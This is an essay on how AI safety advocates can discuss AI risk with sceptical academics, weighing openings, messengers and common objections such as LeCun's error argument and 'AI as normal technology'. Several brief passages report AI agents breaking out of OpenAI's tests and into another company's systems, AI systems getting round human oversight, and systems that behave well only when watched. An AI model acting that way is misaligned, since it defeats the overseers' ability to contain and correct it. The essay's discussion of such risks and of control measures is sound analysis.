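In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn reports that more senior academics tended to dismiss the problem more quickly. He spoke mostly with doctoral students during his studies in Germany, in short chats, long discussions, talks and poster sessions. He suggests that professors may have been more dismissive because their standing depends on their present field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had watched earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. However, he had spoken to only a handful of professors, and some were intrigued. When a reader asked what distinguished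 those professors, Hobbhahn said he thought they expected AI to transform the world soon, but his sample was too small to be sure.

Gates found no such pattern with age, and risk estimates varied little with seniority in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The findings may differ because a professor who accepts a paid interview with a Stanford researcher has already agreed to listen, whereas one who stops at a student's poster has not. None of this evidence justifies excluding senior people.

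It is better to choose experts for what they could add than for how likely they are to agree. If an advocate is unsure whether people could contain a dangerous AI system, a security engineer who thinks containment is possible is a better choice than a sympathetic philosopher. Choosing for agreement would also exclude the critics most likely to find a mistake.

### Who should speak to them

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how openly they talk, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates suspects that an interviewer also has to be something of an insider, such as a colleague, a graduate student or an undergraduate working under a professor at the same university.

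Vael Gates's advantages were a friendly manner, a fair knowledge of AI and the safety arguments, and some marks of status. Gates's Stanford profile page lists a doctorate in neuroscience from Berkeley, so Gates was an academic peer of many participants, though not a specialist in their work. Gates also warned young advocates not to assume that established researchers are as easily influenced as they are. People with long careers have more developed views of the world, so fitting a new idea into those views takes more dialogue than it would with a student.

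As the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggested, a sceptical economist may learn more from another economist than from a well-known AI safety researcher. If the expert doubts that AI can become very capable, a machine learning researcher who can discuss the technical obstacles in detail is probably the better choice.

These are reasonable guesses, but no study has randomly assigned different messengers to the same kind of expert. The choice of messenger could also do harm. *Arkose is closing*, a notice from an organisation that arranged calls with researchers, mentions that poor outreach could make senior people less interested in AI safety, but only as a guess about why funders held back.

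A messenger doesn't need to sound certain. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has briefed British politicians more than 150 times. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she puts competence above confidence. She takes competence to mean knowing the details of your subject, saying how sure you are and admitting when a question is outside your expertise. Competence matters even more with a professor, who may know within minutes whether the speaker is bluffing. Two people usually went to each of her briefings, and a pair might also suit an expert if one knows the expert's field and the other knows AI.

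### Preparing an example, and asking before explaining

García Martínez recommends looking up a politician's past speeches and current projects before the meeting. The equivalent for an academic is to read some of their papers and anything they have said publicly about AI. This shows which step of the argument the academic is equipped to judge, and it may turn up an example they know better than the advocate does.

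Examples can sidetrack the conversation, though. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which all have to meet safety standards before the public uses them, and found that the discussion could turn to bridges and not come back to AI. With an expert on bridges, some of this may be welcome, because that person can say exactly where the comparison with AI fails. Asking the expert to explain this is a better use of the example than presenting it as proof.

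One academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members also recommended fitting the message to a person's politics, which is different from fitting the example to their field. The academic found that left-leaning colleagues responded more to bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship and the military use of AI, and conservatives, surprisingly often, to extinction. An advocate who has all these worries can start with any of them, but someone who mainly fears extinction shouldn't tell a sociologist that the main problem is biased algorithms. García Martínez's rule, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat", applies here because academics tell each other what they have heard.

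In the conversation, the expert should speak first. Hobbhahn often met people who thought that AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Among Gates's participants, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety but only 41 per cent of AI alignment. Two people can talk for ten minutes before noticing that they mean different things, so it helps to ask early what the expert thinks the worry is.

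Vague answers are worth following up with a question. One British parliamentarian assured García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, but a scholar of corporate governance would notice that this is a leading question. It would be better to ask when boards have stopped a profitable product and what made this possible. The scholar may have good examples, from which the advocate can learn something about the argument's weakest point.

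### Stating the argument

Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people but later gave this up. He found that very few people change their lives after one conversation, so nearly every conversation felt like a failure. Trying to convince people also made him less willing to listen to criticism, because he was assuming that he was right. He thought that people who feel pressed to agree react as they would to a doorstep preacher. He came to prefer explaining why some people work on AI safety and letting listeners draw their own conclusions.

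He also found that technical problems made better openings than extinction. He might say that AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, that nobody can read their inner workings, or that people could lose control of a powerful system connected to real tasks. In a simple version, he asked listeners to consider how good GPT-3 was, how fast such models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years if people still didn't understand them. When he began with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously. Some thought he wanted attention, and others suspected him of using a huge imagined loss to make a tiny probability sound important.

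These are one person's impressions, without a record of how each conversation began and ended. Hobbhahn was also getting better at explaining while AI was improving, so he couldn't separate the effect of a new opening from that of practice or the news. His preferred approach rarely led people to act, even when they agreed with him. About a year later he reported that people had become much more receptive, but by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He guessed that fewer than one in ten changed their actions meaningfully.

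### What the reading study measured

Gates and Burns published a pilot study with a similar message in December 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety (one or two more people rated some of them). Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

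"More is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. A talk by Gates about the 97 interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research ranked lower, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith ranked last. Many people who already worry about AI risk admire these last three. In their comments, participants asked for evidence and to hear from AI researchers, and objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

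Small gaps in this ranking mean little. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the results calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time if participants liked the two equally, though a test comparing each participant's two scores would have been more suitable. Participants saw the authors' names, so they may have been rating Steinhardt's standing in their field. They all received the texts in the same order, so an early text may have affected how they read a later one. Gates ran the survey and paid the participants, which could have raised the ratings for Gates's own talk.

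A more basic problem is that none of the three questions measured whether a text had changed anyone's mind. Suppose one reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4 per cent, enjoys an uncontroversial essay, agrees with all of it and still says 4 per cent. Another reader dislikes an essay but can't find the mistake in it and moves from 4 to 8 per cent. The study would rank the first essay higher, although only the second changed its reader's estimate. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, and Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation. In Field's later experiment, too, the best-liked text had no clear effect on beliefs.

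The ratings are still useful for the narrower purpose of choosing what to send before a meeting. An expert who hates the first page will probably stop reading, so a well-liked text may be a good choice. Hobbhahn adds that doctoral students and postdocs tended to take a paper seriously, even one that had not been peer reviewed, but not a blog post.

### Should the conversation open with extinction?

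In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that gentle openings do damage. He urges people to state their real fears plainly, because listeners who notice that a speaker is ashamed of a claim will treat it as shameful. Someone who fears extinction but talks about a lesser danger draws attention away from the real problem and may sound evasive. Soares recalls a dinner where other guests managed only a remark to an elected official about AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity.

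His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his blunt book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with whom they had a slight personal connection also responded well, including two established figures from outside the field, the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church.

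Soares acknowledges that this evidence was filtered. Few of the famous people he emailed without an introduction replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and his table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". An endorsement also shows only that someone found the book worth recommending, not that a milder book would have done worse.

ControlAI's campaign provides larger numbers. Its statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and it asks for binding regulation. Parliamentary staff and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians García Martínez had briefed supported the statement, and by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, it had more than 100 supporters. Fortune (2026) put the number above 125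 in July. The success rate of a single meeting can't be inferred from these totals, because supporters also recruited colleagues and constituents wrote to their MPs. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* also notes that each briefing included a request for public support, so the word "extinction" was only one part of the approach.

The campaign shows that the word "extinction" does not put off every serious person. It is weaker evidence about professors, because most of the politicians knew little about AI and taking public positions is part of their job. The statement also attributes the claim about extinction to other people, so a politician can sign it without personally holding that view. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk on its own, because the listener will ask how, and the advocate then has to prove it from scratch.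 She first shows the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, then explains what worries them.

That list will probably work better with a geneticist, who must rely on other people's judgement of AI, than with a machine learning researcher, who can examine the argument directly. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates don't, but a computer scientist could ask in return what the advocate knows that Yann LeCun doesn't.

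For months, Soares and a friend disagreed about how blunt to be. The friend had helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary business regulation because it said too little about extinction. He admits that each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it didn't favour either view. He also reports the friend's caution that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. Similarly, Hobbhahn's advice dates from when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, so it may no longer hold.

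| | Gradual technical opening | Candour about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Hobbhahn's 100 to 200 conversations; 28 researchers' ratings of readings | Responses to a book; support from British politicians |
| Who was involved | Mostly doctoral students and conference authors | Mostly politicians, security professionals and public figures |
| What it can show | Many young researchers disliked alarm and speculation in 2022 | Many prominent people did not recoil from the subject in 2025 and 2026 |
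| What it cannot show | Whether the gentler opening changed beliefs or actions | Whether professors would respond in the same way, or whether a milder approach would have done worse |

The reading study doesn't clearly favour the gradual approach either. Gates's talk discussed alignment and existential risk throughout and was among the best-liked items, so participants may have disliked Carlsmith's talk more for its philosophical style than for its subject.

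Nobody seems to have tested this directly by assigning experts at random to the gentler or the blunter opening. The number of people required may be the reason. If the gentler opening led 15 per cent of experts to do something new and the blunter one 25 per cent, detecting that difference reliably would take about 250 people in each group, or some 10,000 invitations at Gates's response rate.

In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Hobbhahn did not hide the risk of extinction, and many of his conversations reached it after about half an hour. Soares says that courage is about what people claim, not their tone, and that arrogance can backfire. Both dislike the argument that a catastrophe deserves attention however unlikely it is. They disagree mainly about whether the advocate should state the worst fear at once or wait until the listener can see how it might happen.

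Comments on the forum version of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggest how to speak confidently while leaving room for disagreement. One commenter, who didn't share his certainty, proposed finding a claim you are confident of, such as that there is a real way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and stating it without embarrassment. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. A third noticed that most of the sentences Soares recommended began with "I", which left the listener free to disagree, while those he criticised were worded as if the speaker spoke for both people.

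An advocate could therefore say early on, in one sentence, what they fear and how likely they think it is, then move to the technical step that the expert can judge. No one has tested this against either approach alone, but it avoids a serious problem with long technical introductions. An expert who discovers the real subject after 30 minutes may wonder why the speaker kept it back.

### Inviting objections and offering a next step

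Hobbhahn advises against dismissing a criticism even when it has a well-known reply, because the listener may have been thinking about AI safety for only five minutes. Listening also helped him, as academics pointed him to research on interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and robustness that he hadn't known about, and their questions exposed steps he had skipped. It helps to ask directly which part of the argument seems weakest, then repeat the objection back before answering it. If the advocate has no good answer, the honest response is to say so and write the objection down.

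Politeness can hide disagreement. García Martínez found that parliamentarians never called a meeting a waste of time, so she paid attention to what they did, such as introducing her to a colleague. The same caution seems warranted with academics, since 11 interviewees were open to alignment research but later reported nothing new at work.

One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible actions earlier in the meeting. Requests to academics should be small and use skills they already have. An academic could criticise a short paper, talk to a doctoral student or name a colleague who would disagree. Hobbhahn points out that it is unrealistic to ask a professor to abandon a research programme after an hour's talk, because academics need publications and citations to sustain their careers.

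### A conversation with a sceptical professor

Imagine a professor who studies why aircraft control systems fail and who once told newspaper readers that human extinction from AI was science fiction. A former doctoral student of hers, who now works in machine learning, visits her. He has told her in advance what he wants to discuss, and he begins by asking what she meant by "science fiction."

She says that machines don't want anything and that engineers can switch off a system that misbehaves. He asks which of those matters more to her. "The switch," she says. "I don't care what it wants if I can cut the power."

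He tells her, "I think there's perhaps a 5 per cent chance that we permanently lose control of AI this century, but I'm not confident in that number. Much of the risk depends on whether your switch works. What would you need to see before you trusted one in an aircraft?"

She says the switch must be independent of the system it controls, someone must test it under realistic faults, and the person in charge must notice the problem in time. He describes how AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 and asks which of her conditions failed there.

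"Probably the first," she says. "But that's a badly designed test rig. You can't get from there to the end of humanity."

He agrees that the incident doesn't show that, and says it bears only on whether people can contain such systems. She has made a specific claim that she is well qualified to examine, so he stays with it instead of bringing up competition between companies or the difficulty of detecting deception. He asks if she would read the UN panel's short brief on the incident and write a page on what an aviation regulator would have required. She says she will read it and tell him what is wrong with it, but she won't promise the page.

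She still thinks extinction is far-fetched, and she may be right. If her criticism shows that ordinary aviation practice would have contained the agents, he has reason to lower his 5 per cent estimate, and he should mention her criticism to the next expert he visits.

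## Answering the objections experts raise

Experts keep raising a small set of objections, including the aviation professor's remark about cutting the power. Most have a careless version that an advocate can answer in a sentence and a careful version that a respected researcher defends. Several of the careful versions should change what the advocate believes.

### AI is too far from doing the real work

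Yann LeCun has made the most technical version of this objection. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of introducing an error from which the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. In 2023 LeCun thought models of this kind would not lead to human-level intelligence.

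The arithmetic is right, but today's models often recover from errors by checking their work, noticing mistakes and starting again. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that others have since verified the proof independently. Claude would have been little help with the proof if its errors had only piled up.

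The testing organisation METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Williams, the horizon for certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

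Even people who follow AI for a living have underestimated its progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar underestimate. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030, and a model reached it soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this score meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier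 models had already solved three between them.

Melanie Mitchell's doubts have held up better than LeCun's formula. In 2021 she called it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, and she has long warned that a system can score well on a test through an unintended shortcut. METR's November update, which included tasks that require judgement, partly supports her. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LeCun's formula may still hold to some extent for such work, where the model has no proof checker or failed program to reveal its mistakes.

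The trend line is also less simple than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An advocate who extrapolates a straight line to a date for AGI should give a much wider range, and should make separate forecasts for work that a machine can check and work that needs taste. A mathematician no longer has a fair case for saying that AI can't do serious mathematics, though a historian can, for now, fairly say that it can't choose a question worth asking.

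Fast progress answers an objection about timelines, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Suppose an expert used to give the first of Carlsmith's six steps, that people will be able to build the AI systems in question, a 20 per cent chance, and each of the other five 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these gave 0.6 per cent. If this year's results convince her completely of the first step, the product rises only to 3.1 per cent, because even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence about whether the system that produced it would seek power. An advocate still has to argue for the other five steps.

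### AI is a tool, and people can switch it off

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, while machines didn't evolve that way and have only the goals their builders give them. Even after the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who has worked in AI for decades, also said that people who expect catastrophe are mistaken (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

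The case for AI risk doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate, however. Companies now sell agents that pursue a goal for hours or days, and an agent that has to finish a job has a reason to avoid interruption, whether or not it feels anything. AI systems have already got round human oversight several times, in experiments and in real computer systems. These few cases don't settle the open question about instrumental convergence, which is how far a system would go to avoid interruption.

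Mitchell's second objection concerns the goals themselves. In the best-known story about misalignment, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. Mitchell finds this incoherent, because grasping what people mean is part of being intelligent. Advocates should concede most of this and stop using the story. Current models usually understand instructions well enough. The more serious worry is that a system may understand what its users want and still do something else, because its training rewarded something else.

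The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the tool objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They describe disaster as happening in two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power over the world, and then that power leads to a loss of control. They argue that many safety researchers give up on preventing the first step and instead try to make extremely powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power.

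Their methods come largely from computer security and accident prevention. An organisation can limit an AI system's access to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when a measurement crosses a threshold, make its actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The forecasters and writers at the AI Futures Project, who published a scenario of rapid takeover called *AI 2027*, dispute this claim in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

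Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will become far more capable than people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they expect few other cases. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. An advocate and an expert can both watch for results on those two tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with either view, since a mathematician worked with the model.

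An advocate does better to treat the danger as partly a matter of design than to reply that a superintelligence would outwit every safeguard, which assumes what is in dispute. A system with few permissions and a short task is much safer than one that runs a company's servers for a month. The remaining doubt is whether people will keep AI within such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting accidents to discourage companies from going too far. Whether competition will overwhelm that caution is a question about business, and an economist or a safety regulator may know more about it than either side.

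### Ordinary engineering, testing and regulation will be enough

Industries have often become safer after a period of dangerous competition. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, where companies skimped on safety because other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. They think self-driving cars show the same pattern in AI. Waymo, which they describe as the careful company, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also note that an organisation seldom hands an important decision to a system that hasn't first proved itself on less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would not be given further tasks.

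This record is a good reason to doubt that disaster is the default, but only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use and the early failures are small enough to learn from. People rebuilt steamboats after boilers exploded, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody in a position to write new rules.

The essay's own examples show how testing can mislead. One American company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate during development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned from data showing whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Here the testers made an honest mistake with a passive system. A system that behaves well only while someone is watching would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and say AI will also help detect it.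 They may be right that testers have an advantage because they can look inside the system, but the size of that advantage depends on how well they can interpret what they find.

Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis has two further limits. It explicitly excludes military AI, and it locates most of the risk in deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026 while OpenAI was still testing them. In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call the American government's efforts to prepare underwhelming so far. An expert who says "regulation will deal with it" is therefore partly hoping that legislatures will act, and should be able to name the rule and the agency.

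People in AI safety often speak of alignment as unsolved, as if only a guarantee would count. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if the aim is to make accidents less likely, safety research has already produced many usable ideas. Advocates can learn from this reply that an engineer's partial safeguard is valuable, even if it would not contain a superintelligence.

### There is no precise problem here

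Mathematicians and engineers sometimes make a more basic complaint. A mathematician expects a conjecture that someone could prove or refute, and an engineer expects a specification and a test of whether a product meets it. AI risk seems to offer neither, only words such as "intelligence" that nobody can define. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) takes this furthest in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has been a marketing label since 1956 and never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, recommend films and match photographs of faces, and grouping them suggests that one machine can do all of these things.

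An advocate can accept nearly all of this and state the worry without using the word "superintelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor, who also think the idea is muddled, replace intelligence with capability (which tasks a system can do) and power (how far it can change its surroundings). They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. An advocate can still use these terms to ask what happens when very capable systems gain power.

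The word "intend" in the definition of alignment is harder to replace. Nobody can write down everything that a company's customers want from an agent, let alone everything that humanity wants. An engineer might see this as a serious problem, because companies are already using machines that can't be verified against a specification nobody has written, though an objector may conclude that there is no problem to solve. Some parts of the problem can be stated exactly, and those are often the best ones to bring to a mathematician.

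The objection should make advocates more careful with their language. "Loss of control" has a much more drastic meaning in the *International AI Safety Report* than it does for the UN panel, so a speaker who moves between the two can make a modest incident sound like the start of a catastrophe. A mathematician will also notice if someone presents the theorems about power-seeking as results about the products that companies train.

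### The chain is speculative, and no probability means anything

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident because they have records of millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the composition of the deck. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past events and no precise model from which to calculate a probability. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero.

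Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the most you could defend is 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

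Lohn describes a person's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). If the person sets their ignorance aside, the probability they report is *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*). Two people can therefore both report 25 per cent with very different levels of ignorance.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
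| Certain of catastrophe (*C*) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Certain of no catastrophe (*N*) | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Ignorant (*I*) | 0 | 0.996 |
| Probability, *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plausibility, 1 − *N* | 0.25 | 0.997 |

One expert may have strong evidence and think catastrophe unlikely, while another may have almost no evidence either way. Some of the disagreement over probability estimates may come from experts like these misunderstanding each other.

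Lohn's method makes disagreement clearer, but it doesn't settle what to do. When ignorance is high, nearly everything is plausible, including disasters that no government should spend money on. Refusing to give a probability doesn't remove it from the decision either. Suppose an official turns down a precaution that costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion. If money is all that matters, the official has acted as though the chance of that loss were below 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast with nuclear war, which they count as uncertain but not speculative, is also less sharp than it seems. States prepare for nuclear war even though there is no long record of such wars from which to calculate a rate.

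Their other example is an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative in this sense, and astronomers observed the asteroid until they could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should pay for research that reduces uncertainty about AI. The AI Futures Project objects to the further step of giving a risk low priority because it is speculative. Part of the remaining dispute is practical, because astronomers knew what to measure, while it is much less clear which observation would show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero.

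Because of this objection, advocates should quote fewer bare percentages. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The former student who told the aviation professor "perhaps a 5 per cent chance" could have added that he had weak evidence on both sides and that 5 per cent was only how he would bet. She would then have known to give the figure little weight.

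### AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, though people often take the title to mean that AI is unimpressive. The paper claims that AI will change the world over decades, at roughly the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies, because a new capability has to pass through several slow stages before it matters. Someone has to invent a method, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt.

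Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around the production line. They see signs of the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

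Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI progress stalling, so a breakthrough does not refute it. They said so in their guide, after a disappointing product release had won them converts for what they considered the wrong reason. They also wrote that a reader could accept their conclusion about the economy without accepting the one about safety, or the reverse. Their most important concession is in a footnote, where they wrote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

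The 2026 follow-up also acknowledges that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who don't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator before using a new tool. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue instead that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers if societies invest in preparation. For example, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find security holes in their computer systems. Narayanan defended the normal-technology view again in October 2026, in *The Ezra Klein Show* episode "Intelligence Isn't Power".

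Critics accept different parts of the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson called it among the best and wisest writing on AI and found that jobs and wages so far fit its account, but he asks what follows if it is wrong about risk. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not be continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project rejects the premise of gradual effects and expects advanced AI to spread fast.

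The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than even enthusiasts expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the predictions of 421 forecasters, half of whom thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People are evidently using the products, but revenue doesn't show how much they benefit. Factory owners, for example, paid for electric motors long before they got much benefit from them.

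The concession about self-improvement matters more now than it did in 2025. METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America's summary, found that it might be doubling the pace of progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. It also warns that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which means outsiders can't properly check the finding.

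An AI company is probably where a new model meets the fewest obstacles, since its staff are eager to use it and can start the day it is ready. If the acceleration is real, then, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it, which matters for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so better design can't remove them. The disagreement is therefore about how much a very capable system could do before the rest of society adopted it.

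Advocates should not treat a date for AGI as the date when ordinary life changes, since that change may come decades later. If governments restricted powerful models to a few companies, that might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments start with measures that help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. Advocates have little reason not to ask for these measures, though they may not be enough if the advocates' fears are correct.

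### Bottlenecks will slow growth

Economists have their own version of the argument from slowness. Tyler Cowen, for example, expects the parts of the economy that AI can't improve to hold back the rest. If AI does a share *s* of all work at no cost and people do the remainder as before, output can rise at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times. Automating half of all work could therefore at most double output. Spread over 30 years, a doubling adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards but far less than the explosive growth some people in AI predict.

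By the same formula, the limit is fivefold if machines can do 80 per cent of the work and a hundredfold if they can do 99 per cent. If they could do everything, there would be no limit of this kind. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the last few tasks need a person. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the work AI takes over is often not what was causing the delay. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, for reasons other than a lack of good software.

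Advocates who predict explosive growth within a few years should lower their confidence. Bottlenecks may also make a takeover harder, because a hostile AI system would depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews too. But an economist can forecast growth correctly and still say little about the worst case. An engineered pandemic needs only a few people and one laboratory, and could happen in a year when the economy grew by 2 per cent.

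### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, placed the speech in a month when safety fears had taken over public discussion of AI. Sinha argues that such language, whether it promises utopia or doom, misdirects public concern and derails policy. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders make themselves look indispensable by telling the public that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Meanwhile, people lose benefits or jobs because of faulty systems that are not superintelligent.

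Part of this objection is a testable prediction that hearing about extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasised benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

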